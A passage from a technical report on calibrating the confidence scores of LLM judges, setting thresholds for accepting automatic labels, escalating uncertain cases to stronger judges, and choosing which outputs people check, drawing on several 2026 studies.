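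Platt scaling has two constants, and *b* lets it shift all the scores in one direction. The company needs this because its judge returns "not supported" too often. The company should first express every score as the probability that the answer is supported, so that "not supported" at 0.98 becomes 0.02. A positive *b* then raises all these probabilities, which lowers the judge's confidence in "not supported" and raises its confidence in "supported". Temperature scaling can't do this, because it moves the scores for both verdicts towards 0.5 or both away from it.

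Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It replaces each score with the observed share of right labels at that score, and merges neighbouring groups whose shares are in the wrong order. In the company's table, the shares already rise with the score, so the corrected values are 0.93, 0.75 and 0.675. If the 0.70 group had been right 80% of the time, the method would have merged it with the 0.85 group and given both a value of 0.77. Because the method assumes so little, it needs many more labels, usually hundreds at least, to avoid fitting chance variation in a small sample.

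Platt scaling can fail when it is fitted to few labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted it to 24 labels at a time, and in a fifth of cases it corrected every score to nearly the same value. Temperature scaling is the safer choice with a few dozen labels.

None of the three methods can rank labels better than the original score did, because they never reverse the order of two scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that isotonic regression changed a judge's agreement with the reference labels on which answer was better from 66.3% to 66.5%. If the company sends the 400 least confident labels to people, temperature scaling won't change which 400 they are, but a correction that treats the two verdicts differently can.

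The company must also set its acceptance threshold after correcting the scores. Afrin and Shihab corrected scores with Platt scaling but kept accepting labels at 0.5 or above. Many scores then fell below 0.5, so the share of labels accepted dropped from 74% to 37%. The penalty for errors and unused labels rose from 0.51 to 0.73 per label, where an unused label counts as 0.5.

### How the signals compare

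Landesberg asked a judge which answer was better in each of 490 pairs, then compared the judge's token probabilities with its stated probabilities that answer A was better. The table shows how often A was actually better.

| Range | Stated: average | Stated: A better | Token: average | Token: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
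| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The mean error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These means give each range equal weight, regardless of how many pairs it contains. Most of the token probabilities were in the top and bottom ranges, where the errors are large, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably raise their mean error. Stated probabilities in the middle of the scale are also a poor guide to which answer is better, since A was better less often when the judge gave it a probability of 0.69 than when the judge gave it 0.43.

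Radharapu and colleagues compared their probe with stated confidence and agreement over ten samples. The table gives the ECE for two of the eight judges they tested. They trained the probe on part of PPE, a collection of answer pairs with separate sets for correctness and human preference. They did not train it on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge | Dataset | Stated | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
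| Llama 70B | PPE correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| | PPE preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | PPE correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| | PPE preference | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe has the lowest error in five of the eight rows, but the comparison favours it because it learned from 4,000 labelled verdicts while the other signals were left uncorrected. It was hardly better than stated confidence at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.581 with Llama 70B and 0.712 with Qwen 32B, compared with 0.580 and 0.692 for stated confidence. Temperature or Platt scaling of the stated confidence might therefore have achieved much of the same gain with far fewer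 labels. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.51 with both judges, barely better than chance.

Ibrahim and Zaki compared the stated confidence of 19 language models with the scores of Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of labels and returns a probability for each. They used 18 labelling tasks from social science, such as recognising hate speech, emotions and political ideology. Jev's median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157. Three of Anthropic's models had a lower error with stated confidence, the lowest being Claude Opus 5 at 0.066, and the other 16 language models had a higher error than Jev.

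Jev was well calibrated on the median task, but not on every task. When labelling empathy in conversations between people giving each other support, it gave 78% of the items a confidence of 0.9 or more. Only 38% of those labels were right, about the same as for all the items. A classifier trained on labelled examples had reached an F1 of 0.72 on this task, while none of the language models, which had only written instructions, got above 0.32. The labels probably follow a rule that the instructions don't convey, so a model can confidently apply a slightly different one. Ibrahim and Zaki also expected Jev's calibration to be unusually poor at recognising features of Indian English, but there it had the lowest calibration error of all the models, at 0.063.

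### Why studies disagree about the best signal

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding that stated confidence is almost uncorrelated with accuracy, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 5 clearly doesn't fit that description, but recent models from other developers still vary a lot. GPT-5.6 Luna had a median ECE of 0.333 in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, so a team can't assume that a new model's stated confidence is well calibrated.

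Calibration also depends on task difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found them more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This helps explain the RewardBench rows in the table. Llama 70B and Qwen 32B are right on about 90% of those pairs, so a judge that nearly always states high confidence looks well calibrated. The probe was trained on harder pairs, and its scores on these were too low.

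For the same answers, the prompt used to measure token probabilities can determine whether they or stated confidence better distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) recorded short answers and stated confidence from five open models on four datasets, then measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probabilities averaged 0.57 when measured after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The better signal clearly changed between these two prompts in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. A team that uses token probabilities should therefore measure them after the prompt that produced the verdict.

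Kim and Kang also asked models to rate answers written by someone else, which is closer to what a judge does. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 68% of pairs they gave it the same or less. Writing a correct answer in its more usual form raised confidence by 0.114. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered from memory, so a strong judge given the manual should do better.

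A confidence score given before any reasoning can reflect little more than how hard the question looks, while one given afterwards can reflect the particular answer. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give a separate score at each point. Reasoning can also make token probabilities less useful. Once the labeller has written "so the manual excludes this", it is almost certain to write "not supported" next, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

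The best confidence signal can depend on the measure used, even on the same data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 very hard science questions. Agreement between sampled answers had the strongest correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence. But when only the most confident answers were kept, choosing them by stated confidence left fewer errors than choosing them by agreement. With 50 questions, neither difference is reliable.

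Stated confidence is probably the company's best choice, because it is cheap and the company can use the 300 labels to correct its scale. If the company compares several signals, it should choose mainly by AUROC, because a correction can fix poor calibration but not poor ranking.

### When to calibrate again

A calibrated labeller can become miscalibrated when the outputs it labels change, even if the labeller itself doesn't. Suppose the company launches a new assistant, and the share of unsupported answers rises from 7% to 20%. The judge's error rates on supported and unsupported answers both stay the same, and its overall accuracy falls only from 86% to 84%. But its "supported" verdicts are now right 92% of the time instead of 98%, and its "not supported" verdicts are right 58% of the time instead of 29%. The old correction would now give too much confidence to "supported" verdicts and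 too little to "not supported" ones.

Bayes' rule can adjust the scores if only the share of unsupported answers has changed, but usually the judge's errors change too. A new topic may contain exclusions that the judge doesn't recognise, or a new assistant may copy the manual's wording more closely. Afrin and Shihab tried a correction that assumes only the shares have changed, and it worsened the Brier score in 49% of cases.

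Their main experiment used eight small judges and eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summaries. They fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, in 448 combinations. The table gives the share of combinations in which the correction worsened the Brier score.

| Correction | Share made worse |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | 13% |
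| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 9% |

Four somewhat stronger judges started with better scores, and Platt scaling from another task made those scores worse in 55% of combinations. So a few labels from the new task are more useful than a correction from an old one. But 16 labels don't make the scores accurate. Temperature scaling on those labels reduced the average ECE from 0.39 to 0.25, although tests on only 24 answers exaggerate this error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work in which about 50 labels restored most of the lost calibration, as long as the model still ranked its answers well.

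A correction also needs to be refitted when the judge, prompt or confidence scale changes. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.15 to 0.73 when the prompt changed, and a correction fitted with one prompt didn't work with the other. Radharapu and colleagues warn that a probe may need retraining whenever the judge is retrained, because it depends on the judge's internals. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that a learned calibrator often still helped on differently trained versions of a model, but less consistently when the training had changed the model's internal representations more.

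If the company changes the judge or the prompt, the human labels are still valid. It can run the new judge on the same 300 answers and fit the correction again, paying only for 300 judge calls. If the answers themselves change, because of a new assistant, product or language, the company needs new human labels, which cost much more.

The company can watch for such changes without labels by tracking the average confidence and the share of "not supported" verdicts. A sudden shift in either is a reason to label a new sample. Steady figures don't prove that the calibration still holds, because the judge can make more mistakes while its scores look the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new data without labels from that data or an assumption about how it differs from the old data.

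## Deciding which automatic labels to accept

Once the company has corrected its judge's confidence scores, it has to decide how high a score must be for a label to enter the dataset without a human check. A lower threshold lets in more labels but also more mistakes. The company can set the threshold by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a check, or by limiting the share of accepted labels that may be wrong.

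### Coverage against error

The 300 calibration answers show what each threshold would let through. The scores here are the judge's original ones.

| Lowest score accepted | Labels accepted | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 200 | 67% | 14 | 7% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 87% | 29 | 11% |
| 0.70 | 300 | 100% | 42 | 14% |

Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.98 to 0.85 adds 60 labels, of which 15 (25%) are wrong. The overall error rate rises by only about 4 points because it also includes the 200 more accurate labels already accepted at 0.98.

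Coverage can fall sharply when the error limit is strict. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested several limits on judges choosing the better of two answers from MT-Bench. Llama 3.1 70B, which was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, kept all its labels at a limit of 25%, 79% at 15%, 54% at 10% and only 7% at 5%. Qwen2.5 7B kept 25% of its labels at the 10% limit and 2% at the 5% limit.

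### Comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a check

Suppose a label has a probability *p* of being right, a wrong label costs *c*ₑ and a human check costs *c*ₕ. Accepting the label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*ₑ. If the check always gives the right label, the company should escalate when

$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_h, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1-\frac{c_h}{c_e}$$

If a check costs \$3 and a wrong label costs \$30, the confidence threshold for accepting a label is 1 − 3/30 = 0.90. Labels in the judge's top group have a corrected confidence of 0.93, so accepting one costs \$2.10 on average, less than a check. Accepting the label for the warranty answer, at 0.80, would cost \$6 on average, so it goes to a reviewer. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, a check removes less error and the threshold falls to 0.85.

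The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a wrong label cost \$60 and a check cost \$3, the threshold would be 0.95, and a label with an uncorrected judge score of 0.98 would be accepted. But labels with that score are wrong 7% of the time, so accepting one would cost \$4.20 on average, more than the \$3 check. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, whether it makes them too high or too low.

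They also tested whether language models apply the rule themselves. Eight models predicted human decisions such as loan approvals, were told how accurate such predictions usually were, and chose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. When the loss from a wrong action was four times the loss from an escalation, the right threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose the option with the lower expected loss 62% of the time by default, and 79% of the time when it was given the loss ratio and could reason first. A line of code can compare a probability with a threshold without error, so a team should take only the probability from the judge and apply the threshold in code.

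### Why an observed error rate is not a guarantee

The harm from a wrong label is often hard to estimate, so the company may prefer to promise the people who train on the data that at most 10% of the accepted labels are wrong. The top group's sample had 14 errors in 200 labels, or 7%, which is below that limit. But if the group's true error rate were 10%, a sample of 200 would still contain 14 or fewer errors about 9% of the time.

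An exact upper bound takes this luck into account. For *k* errors among *n* accepted labels, the one-sided 95% bound is the error rate *R* at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time:

$$P\big(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k\big)=0.05$$

Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of errors in *n* independent labels that are each wrong with probability *R*. For 14 errors in 200 labels, the bound on the error rate is 10.7%, so the company can't promise a rate of 10% or less with 95% confidence.

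More calibration labels would lower the bound. With 21 errors in 300 accepted labels, also 7%, the bound is 9.9%. Getting 300 accepted labels takes about 450 calibration answers, since the top group holds two thirds of the answers. Even then, a judge with a true error rate of 7% would fail the test roughly half the time, because its observed rate is as likely to be above 7% as below. For an 80% chance of passing, the company would need roughly 840 calibration answers, which is most of its budget of human labels.

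A stricter threshold is cheaper. Suppose the company gets finer scores for the 200 answers in the top group, for example by averaging over the digits of the stated probability.

| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Errors | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 33% | 3 | 7.6% |
| 0.98 | 150 | 50% | 8 | 9.4% |
| 0.97 | 200 | 67% | 14 | 10.7% |

With a threshold of 0.98, the company would keep its promise and accept about 5,000 of its 10,000 labels. Because this test counts errors directly, the scores don't have to be calibrated, but they do have to rank right labels above wrong ones well enough to leave a useful number of labels above the threshold.

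### Trying several thresholds

The 95% bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. If the company tries 20 thresholds that all have a true error rate just above 10%, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is higher.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so each of the three in the table would have to pass at 1.7%. A true error rate of 10% would produce 8 or fewer errors in 150 labels about 3% of the time, so the threshold of 0.98 would fail and coverage would drop to 33%.

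Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. Before looking at the errors, the company orders the thresholds from strictest to loosest. It then tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. Here 0.99 and 0.98 pass and 0.97 fails, so the company uses 0.98. The company breaks its promise only if it passes the first threshold in the sequence whose true error rate is too high, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The strictest threshold must still accept at least 29 labels, because with fewer the bound stays above 10% even if there are no errors.

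### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) builds this test into a complete procedure for preference pairs. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and an allowed chance of missing it. Jung and colleagues set that chance at 10% and, in most of their experiments, calibrated on 500 human-labelled pairs.

The confidence score comes from "simulated annotators". The judge's prompt contains five choices made by one human annotator, and the judge gives a probability to each answer in the new pair. It repeats this with examples from four other annotators. The answer with the higher average probability across the five runs wins, and that average is the confidence score. Where each pair has only one human label, the five prompts use different sets of examples.

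For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of answers to general instructions, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.217 with token probabilities to 0.095. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, the error rose only to 0.113, so most of the gain did not depend on imitating people. Averaging over several prompts seems to matter more than whose preferences they contain.

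The procedure then runs judges from cheap to expensive:

1. Mistral 7B labels every pair. Fixed-sequence testing on the calibration pairs sets its threshold, and the procedure accepts the labels above it.
2. GPT-3.5 labels the remaining pairs. Its threshold comes only from calibration pairs that Mistral also left undecided, because these are harder than average.
3. GPT-4 does the same with what is left. The procedure returns no label for pairs on which GPT-4 is also below its threshold.

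Each judge gets a third of the allowed chance of failure. If all three judges' error rates are below the limit, the combined set's error rate is too. Splitting the allowance makes the test for each judge stricter. If the company used two judges and gave each 2.5%, its threshold of 0.98 would no longer pass.

Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of two datasets, Chatbot Arena conversations and TL;DR summaries. The table compares the procedure with two simpler ways of using GPT-4.

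| Method | Chatbot Arena, target 85%: coverage | Target met | TL;DR, target 90%: coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equal to the target | 95.2% | 0.1% of runs | 89.6% | 42.0% of runs |
| Lowest threshold whose observed error is within the limit | 60.9% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges with fixed-sequence testing | 63.2% | 91.0% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second method fails about half the time because it picks a threshold right at the error limit, where the true error is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Testing raised the success rate to the intended 90% with little change in coverage.

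The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. With five, the Chatbot Arena procedure cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4 call and still covered 60.9% of pairs. The other four annotators therefore added little coverage but more than quadrupled the cost.

The pairs without a label were also harder for people. Annotators agreed with the majority on 81.5% of them, compared with 90.2% of the accepted pairs.

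### Two guarantees that promise something different

*SCOPE* works with one judge and a cheaper confidence score. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the average of its two probabilities for the same answer, *p̄*, determines its uncertainty:

$$s = -\big[\bar p\ln\bar p+(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big]$$

If the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the mean *p̄* is 0.7 and its entropy *s* is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69. The method chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most α times the number of accepted labels, where α is the error limit.

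For the company's top group, this gives 14 − 0.10 × 200 = −6, so *SCOPE* would accept the 200 labels that fail the exact test, because its limit applies to the average over many possible calibration sets. The company has only one calibration set, and its own error rate can be well above the limit even when the average is not.

The average guarantee also does not hold in general. Suppose every label has an 11% chance of being wrong, whatever its score. Then every threshold has an error rate of 11%, and a rule with a 10% limit should accept nothing. But there is a 31% chance that the ten most confident calibration labels are all right, in which case *SCOPE* accepts some labels. The proof treats the calibration labels as interchangeable with a new label even after they have been used to set the threshold.

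With 1,000 calibration pairs, the rule kept the average error within the 10% limit, at between 9.7% and 9.9% across four judges and three datasets. Badshah and colleagues also report up to 2.4 times the coverage of a threshold without the correction, but the simpler method used a different confidence score in that comparison. Because the correction can only make the rule stricter, the gain must come from judging each pair in both orders.

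*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the limit to the error across all items, counting human labels as correct. It sends easy items to a fast model, harder ones to a model that reasons at length, and the hardest to people. Two thresholds on an uncertainty score separate the three groups. The method picks the cheapest pair of thresholds whose upper bound on the error is within the limit.

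A 10% limit on errors in the whole dataset is much easier to meet. If people labelled everything outside the company's top group, there would be 14 errors in 300 labels, with an upper bound of 7.2% on the error rate. But the company would then need about 3,300 human labels, and it has only 400 for this purpose. The limit would also allow 15% of the accepted labels to be wrong.

On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, *HyPAC* cut the cost by 78.5% compared with having people label everything, with an average error of 4.0% against a limit of 5%. Using only the fast model and people, without the reasoning model, saved 70.9%. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions, the reasoning model raised the saving only from 49.0% to 49.4%. These percentages are hard to apply elsewhere because Zeng and colleagues set the price of a human label equal to that of 32,768 tokens of model output. The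 MATH-500 error had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, so individual runs could well have exceeded the 5% limit.

### When confidence ranks labels badly

If a judge is often wrong when it is most confident, a strict confidence threshold doesn't help much. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a small neural network to produce the confidence score. The network learns to score labels that match human choices higher than labels that don't, by a margin adjusted during training. On AlpacaEval, this raised the AUROC of Mistral 7B's confidence scores to 0.67, from 0.58 with simulated annotators.

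They then used the scores in the procedure from *Trust or Escalate*, with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B as judges. The target was 85% agreement, and the table shows how often the procedure met it in 1,000 runs.

| Dataset | Threshold equal to the target | Simulated annotators | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 46.9% | 51.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 36.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
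| TL;DR | 31.8% | 73.6% | 79.2% |

On two datasets, accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.85 never gave 85% agreement. The trained score did better than the simulated annotators everywhere, but it reached the 90% target on only two of the four datasets. With a second set of judges, it didn't reach the target on any of them.

Poor ranking, which Jin and colleagues blame for such failures, can't fully explain them. Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first threshold that fails, so poor ranking should reduce coverage but leave the guarantee intact. Runs that accept no labels may account for part of the shortfall, since in Jung and colleagues' results a judge with 0% coverage also has a success rate of 0%.

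The trained score uses about 3,000 additional examples for each dataset, so a company with 1,000 human labels couldn't train it this way. With five examples from each of five annotators, it also needs up to 155 judge calls per pair.

Ranking gets harder when the judge chooses among many answers, because its probability is spread over all of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision into two steps. The first step finds how long a shortlist must be to contain the human favourite, say, 90% of the time. If the favourite is among the judge's top three for 90 of 99 calibration questions, the shortlist has three answers. The second step picks one of them if its lead over the others passes a tested threshold. If the pick is right at least 90% of the time when the favourite is on the list, overall agreement is at least 0.9 × 0.9 =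 81%. This also assumes that the shortlist misses the favourite no more often among accepted questions than among all questions.

With ten answers per question and GPT-OSS 120B judging TL;DR summaries, the reported coverage rose from 56% with the one-step method to 70%, and the share of runs that met the 81% target rose from 76% to 97%. However, the figures for the one-step method are inconsistent. Its average agreement was 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so at most about 16% of runs could have fallen below 81%, even allowing for rounding, yet the reported share is 24%. The idea is plausible, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

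### Escalating to a stronger judge

A threshold of 0.98 leaves about 5,000 of the company's answers without an accepted label, and people can check only 400. A stronger judge could label the rest. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with Jev, the commercial model that returns only a label and probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jev cost \$0.044 per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 Astra cost \$12.18.

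Jev judged each preference pair in both orders. If its average confidence was at least 0.9, the researchers accepted its verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing Jev's verdict. The researchers set this threshold using 96 pairs and tested it on 1,610 others.

| Pairs | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
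| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |

On RewardBench, the combination of Jev and GPT-6 beat GPT-6 alone because the two models made different mistakes and Jev made most of its mistakes at low confidence. The saving was much smaller on JudgeBench, which has more questions where the judge must work out an answer, such as logic puzzles and code. In single judgements on all 350 JudgeBench pairs, Jev made 75 errors, and GPT-6 made 15 of the same ones, which no threshold can correct.

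A team can choose this threshold by running both judges on about 100 labelled items. For each possible threshold, it records *d*ᵢ, which is 1 if the combination is right on item *i* and the stronger judge alone is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. It then takes the loosest threshold for which

$$\bar d-1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}\ge -0.02$$

where *d̄* is the average, *s*ₐ its standard deviation across items (written *s_d* in the formula) and *n* the number of items. This keeps the estimated loss within 2 points, with an allowance for chance. Using *d̄* alone, the team would lose more than 2 points about 45% of the time. The allowance reduces that to about 5%. It is still too optimistic when the two methods agree on every item. The formula then gives a loss of zero, but after 100 items without a loss the true loss could still be about 3%.

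Li, Miao and colleagues tried the rule on 570 pairs from two new sources of hard questions. Jev and GPT-6 together matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 76.1% for Jev alone. The rule escalated 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the fee.

For the company, even that saving hardly matters. At the price in the study, GPT-6 could judge all 10,000 answers for about \$122, while 1,000 human labels at \$3 each would cost \$3,000. Adding manual pages to the inputs would raise the fee, but the company should probably still use the stronger judge throughout. Using a cheap judge first is worth the extra work when there are millions of outputs to label.

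### New outputs and bad subgroups

All these guarantees assume that new outputs and the calibration set could be random draws from the same source. Moderate differences between the two may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some models and tested on answers from others, at least 90% of runs still met the target.

Other changes do more damage. In the RM-Bench pairs, the researchers varied how elaborately each answer was written. Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was more elaborate, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was. A threshold calibrated on the first kind of pair would be much too loose for the second.

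A guarantee can also hold for the whole dataset but fail badly for part of it. In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the combination gained 0.8 points on RewardBench and lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. Over all 1,610 pairs, it lost only 0.1 points, because most of the pairs came from RewardBench.

The company's accepted labels could have the same problem. Suppose that of the 150 calibration labels above 0.98, 138 are "supported" with 2 errors and 12 are "not supported" with 6 errors. The overall error rate is 5.3% and passes the test, but half of the accepted "not supported" labels are wrong. Training on them would teach a model to avoid answers that the manual supports.

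Separate thresholds for the two verdicts would solve this with enough labels, but 12 labels are too few to certify any threshold at 10%. The company should therefore accept only "supported" verdicts automatically and escalate every "not supported" one. Its first judge returns "not supported" on 17% of answers, or about 1,700 of the 10,000, and most of these 1,700 would have to go to the stronger judge.

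## Choosing which outputs people check

At the threshold of 0.90 from the cost comparison, the company accepts the labels in its judge's top group, which leaves about 3,333 of its 10,000 answers without an accepted label. It has 400 targeted checks, so people can read about one in eight of those answers. A stronger judge can relabel the others, but it makes mistakes too, so the company still has to decide where the 400 checks are most useful.

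### What 400 checks can correct

The 300 calibration answers show how often each selection rule would lead a reviewer to a wrong label. The company tried a second LLM judge, and the table includes a rule based on it. The two judges disagreed on 30 of the 300 answers, and the first judge was wrong on 18 of those 30.

| Which 400 answers people check | Share with a wrong label | Labels corrected | Accuracy of all 10,000 labels afterwards |
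|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 14% | 56 | 86.6% |
| Answers with the lowest score (0.70) | 32.5% | 130 | 87.3% |
| Answers on which the two judges disagree | 60% | 240 | 88.4% |
| Answers the first judge calls "not supported" | 71% | 282 | 88.8% |

Checking the outputs with the lowest scores corrects more than twice as many labels as checking outputs at random, but accuracy rises only from 86% to 87.3%. Even if every checked label were wrong, correcting them all would raise accuracy only to 90%, leaving 1,000 wrong labels. The last two shares are rough because they come from 30 and 51 calibration answers.

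Accuracy is also an incomplete goal, because labelling every answer "supported" would raise it to 93% and hide every unsupported answer.

The company can check the labels with the highest expected harm. A wrong "supported" label trains a model to repeat a false claim, while a wrong "not supported" label trains it to avoid a good answer. In total, 2.4% of the "supported" verdicts are wrong, compared with 71% of the "not supported" verdicts. Checking a random "supported" verdict is therefore the better choice only if a wrong "supported" label does more than about 29 times as much harm as a wrong "not supported" label. Ranking by harm will also leave many less harmful mistakes uncorrected.

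### What each rule overlooks

If people check only the answers on which the two judges disagree, they will miss every mistake that both judges make. In the calibration set, both judges are wrong on 24 of the 270 answers on which they agree, which suggests that they are both wrong on about 800 such answers in the full dataset.

Low confidence scores can't be used to find labels that a labeller failed to give. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent could give each record several labels. Reviewers added 136 missing labels and removed 30 in a random sample of 293 records. In 25 other records with low-confidence labels, they added 2 and removed 25. A team that checked only the low-confidence records would have concluded that the agent gave too many labels, when its main fault was giving too few.

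*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) compared several selection rules on the same outputs. Three models translated 15,493 passages from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Metzger then sampled 3,000 of the translations, oversampling those that looked risky. Three stronger models compared these with a published English translation and marked 207 as having major errors. The selection rules did not use the published translation.

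| Rule for choosing translations | Major errors found by checking 10% | By checking 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average score from three stronger models | 81.6% | 94.7% |
| Lowest average score from models similar to the translators | 61.4% | 79.2% |
| Widest disagreement between the stronger models' scores | 45.9% | – |
| Rare source wording, combined with disagreement between translations | – | 71.0% |
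| Poor match after translating back into Pali | – | 67.1% |
| Random choice (expected) | 10% | 20% |

Disagreement did worse than low scores because it misses translations that all three models score low. Rare wording shows that a passage is hard to translate, but not whether a particular translation is wrong. When Metzger added rare wording to the stronger models' scores with equal weight, the AUROC for major errors fell from 0.970 to 0.926. But a team can measure rare wording before producing any translations.

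The figure of 81.6% is probably too high, because the same three models gave the scores and decided which translations had major errors. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 translations himself. On these, the stronger models' scores had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.755 for disagreement between them, so the rules rank in the same order when tested against human labels. Of the 50 translations with the lowest scores, 43 had major errors. The rule is also better at finding serious mistakes than mistakes in general, since the 10% of translations it selected contained 81.6% of the major errors but only 48.2% of all errors.

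### Ignorance and disagreement

A human check is most useful when a reviewer has information that the judge lacks. If the judge's label doesn't account for an exclusion in the manual, one careful reading settles the label. But on an unclear case, such as the machine and battery with different warranties, reviewers may disagree, and another label depends mainly on which reviewer reads the answer.

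When language models disagree about how to label a text, people often do too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and labelled the same texts themselves. The models disagreed most on the texts that people also disagreed about. Checking these texts is less useful for correcting individual labels, but Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending them to people because they show where the written definition is unclear. When the researchers clarified one vague definition, people agreed more with one another and with the models.

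Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For each output, the judge predicts the shares *q* of reviewers who would choose each label. The model counts this prediction as if it were λ human labels, where λ is its trust in the judge on that output. After *n* real labels with counts *c*, its estimate of the shares is

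$$m=\frac{\lambda q+c}{\lambda+n}$$

The model learns λ from outputs that already have human labels, using features such as how closely an output resembles them. It then splits the entropy *H* of its estimate, a measure of total uncertainty, into two parts:

$$H(m)=\underbrace{E[H(p)]}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

Here *p* is the unknown true set of shares, and *E* is the average over the values of *p* that remain plausible. More labels reduce *I* but leave real disagreement unchanged.

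Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two answers, and λ is 5 for both. One answer has no human labels, and the other has ten, five for each side. Both have a total uncertainty of 0.69, so a rule based on the total ranks them equally. The ignorance part is 0.090 for the unlabelled answer and 0.032 for the labelled one, so the next human label should go to the unlabelled answer.

Lail tested the method with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. The judge read a description of each die, predicted how often each side would come up, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the description contained no information about the bias, the judge's average confidence was about 91. With weak information, confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about as poor as with no information. With strong descriptions, the predictions were almost perfect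 and confidence was about 15. Choosing the dice with the lowest stated confidence was no better than choosing at random.

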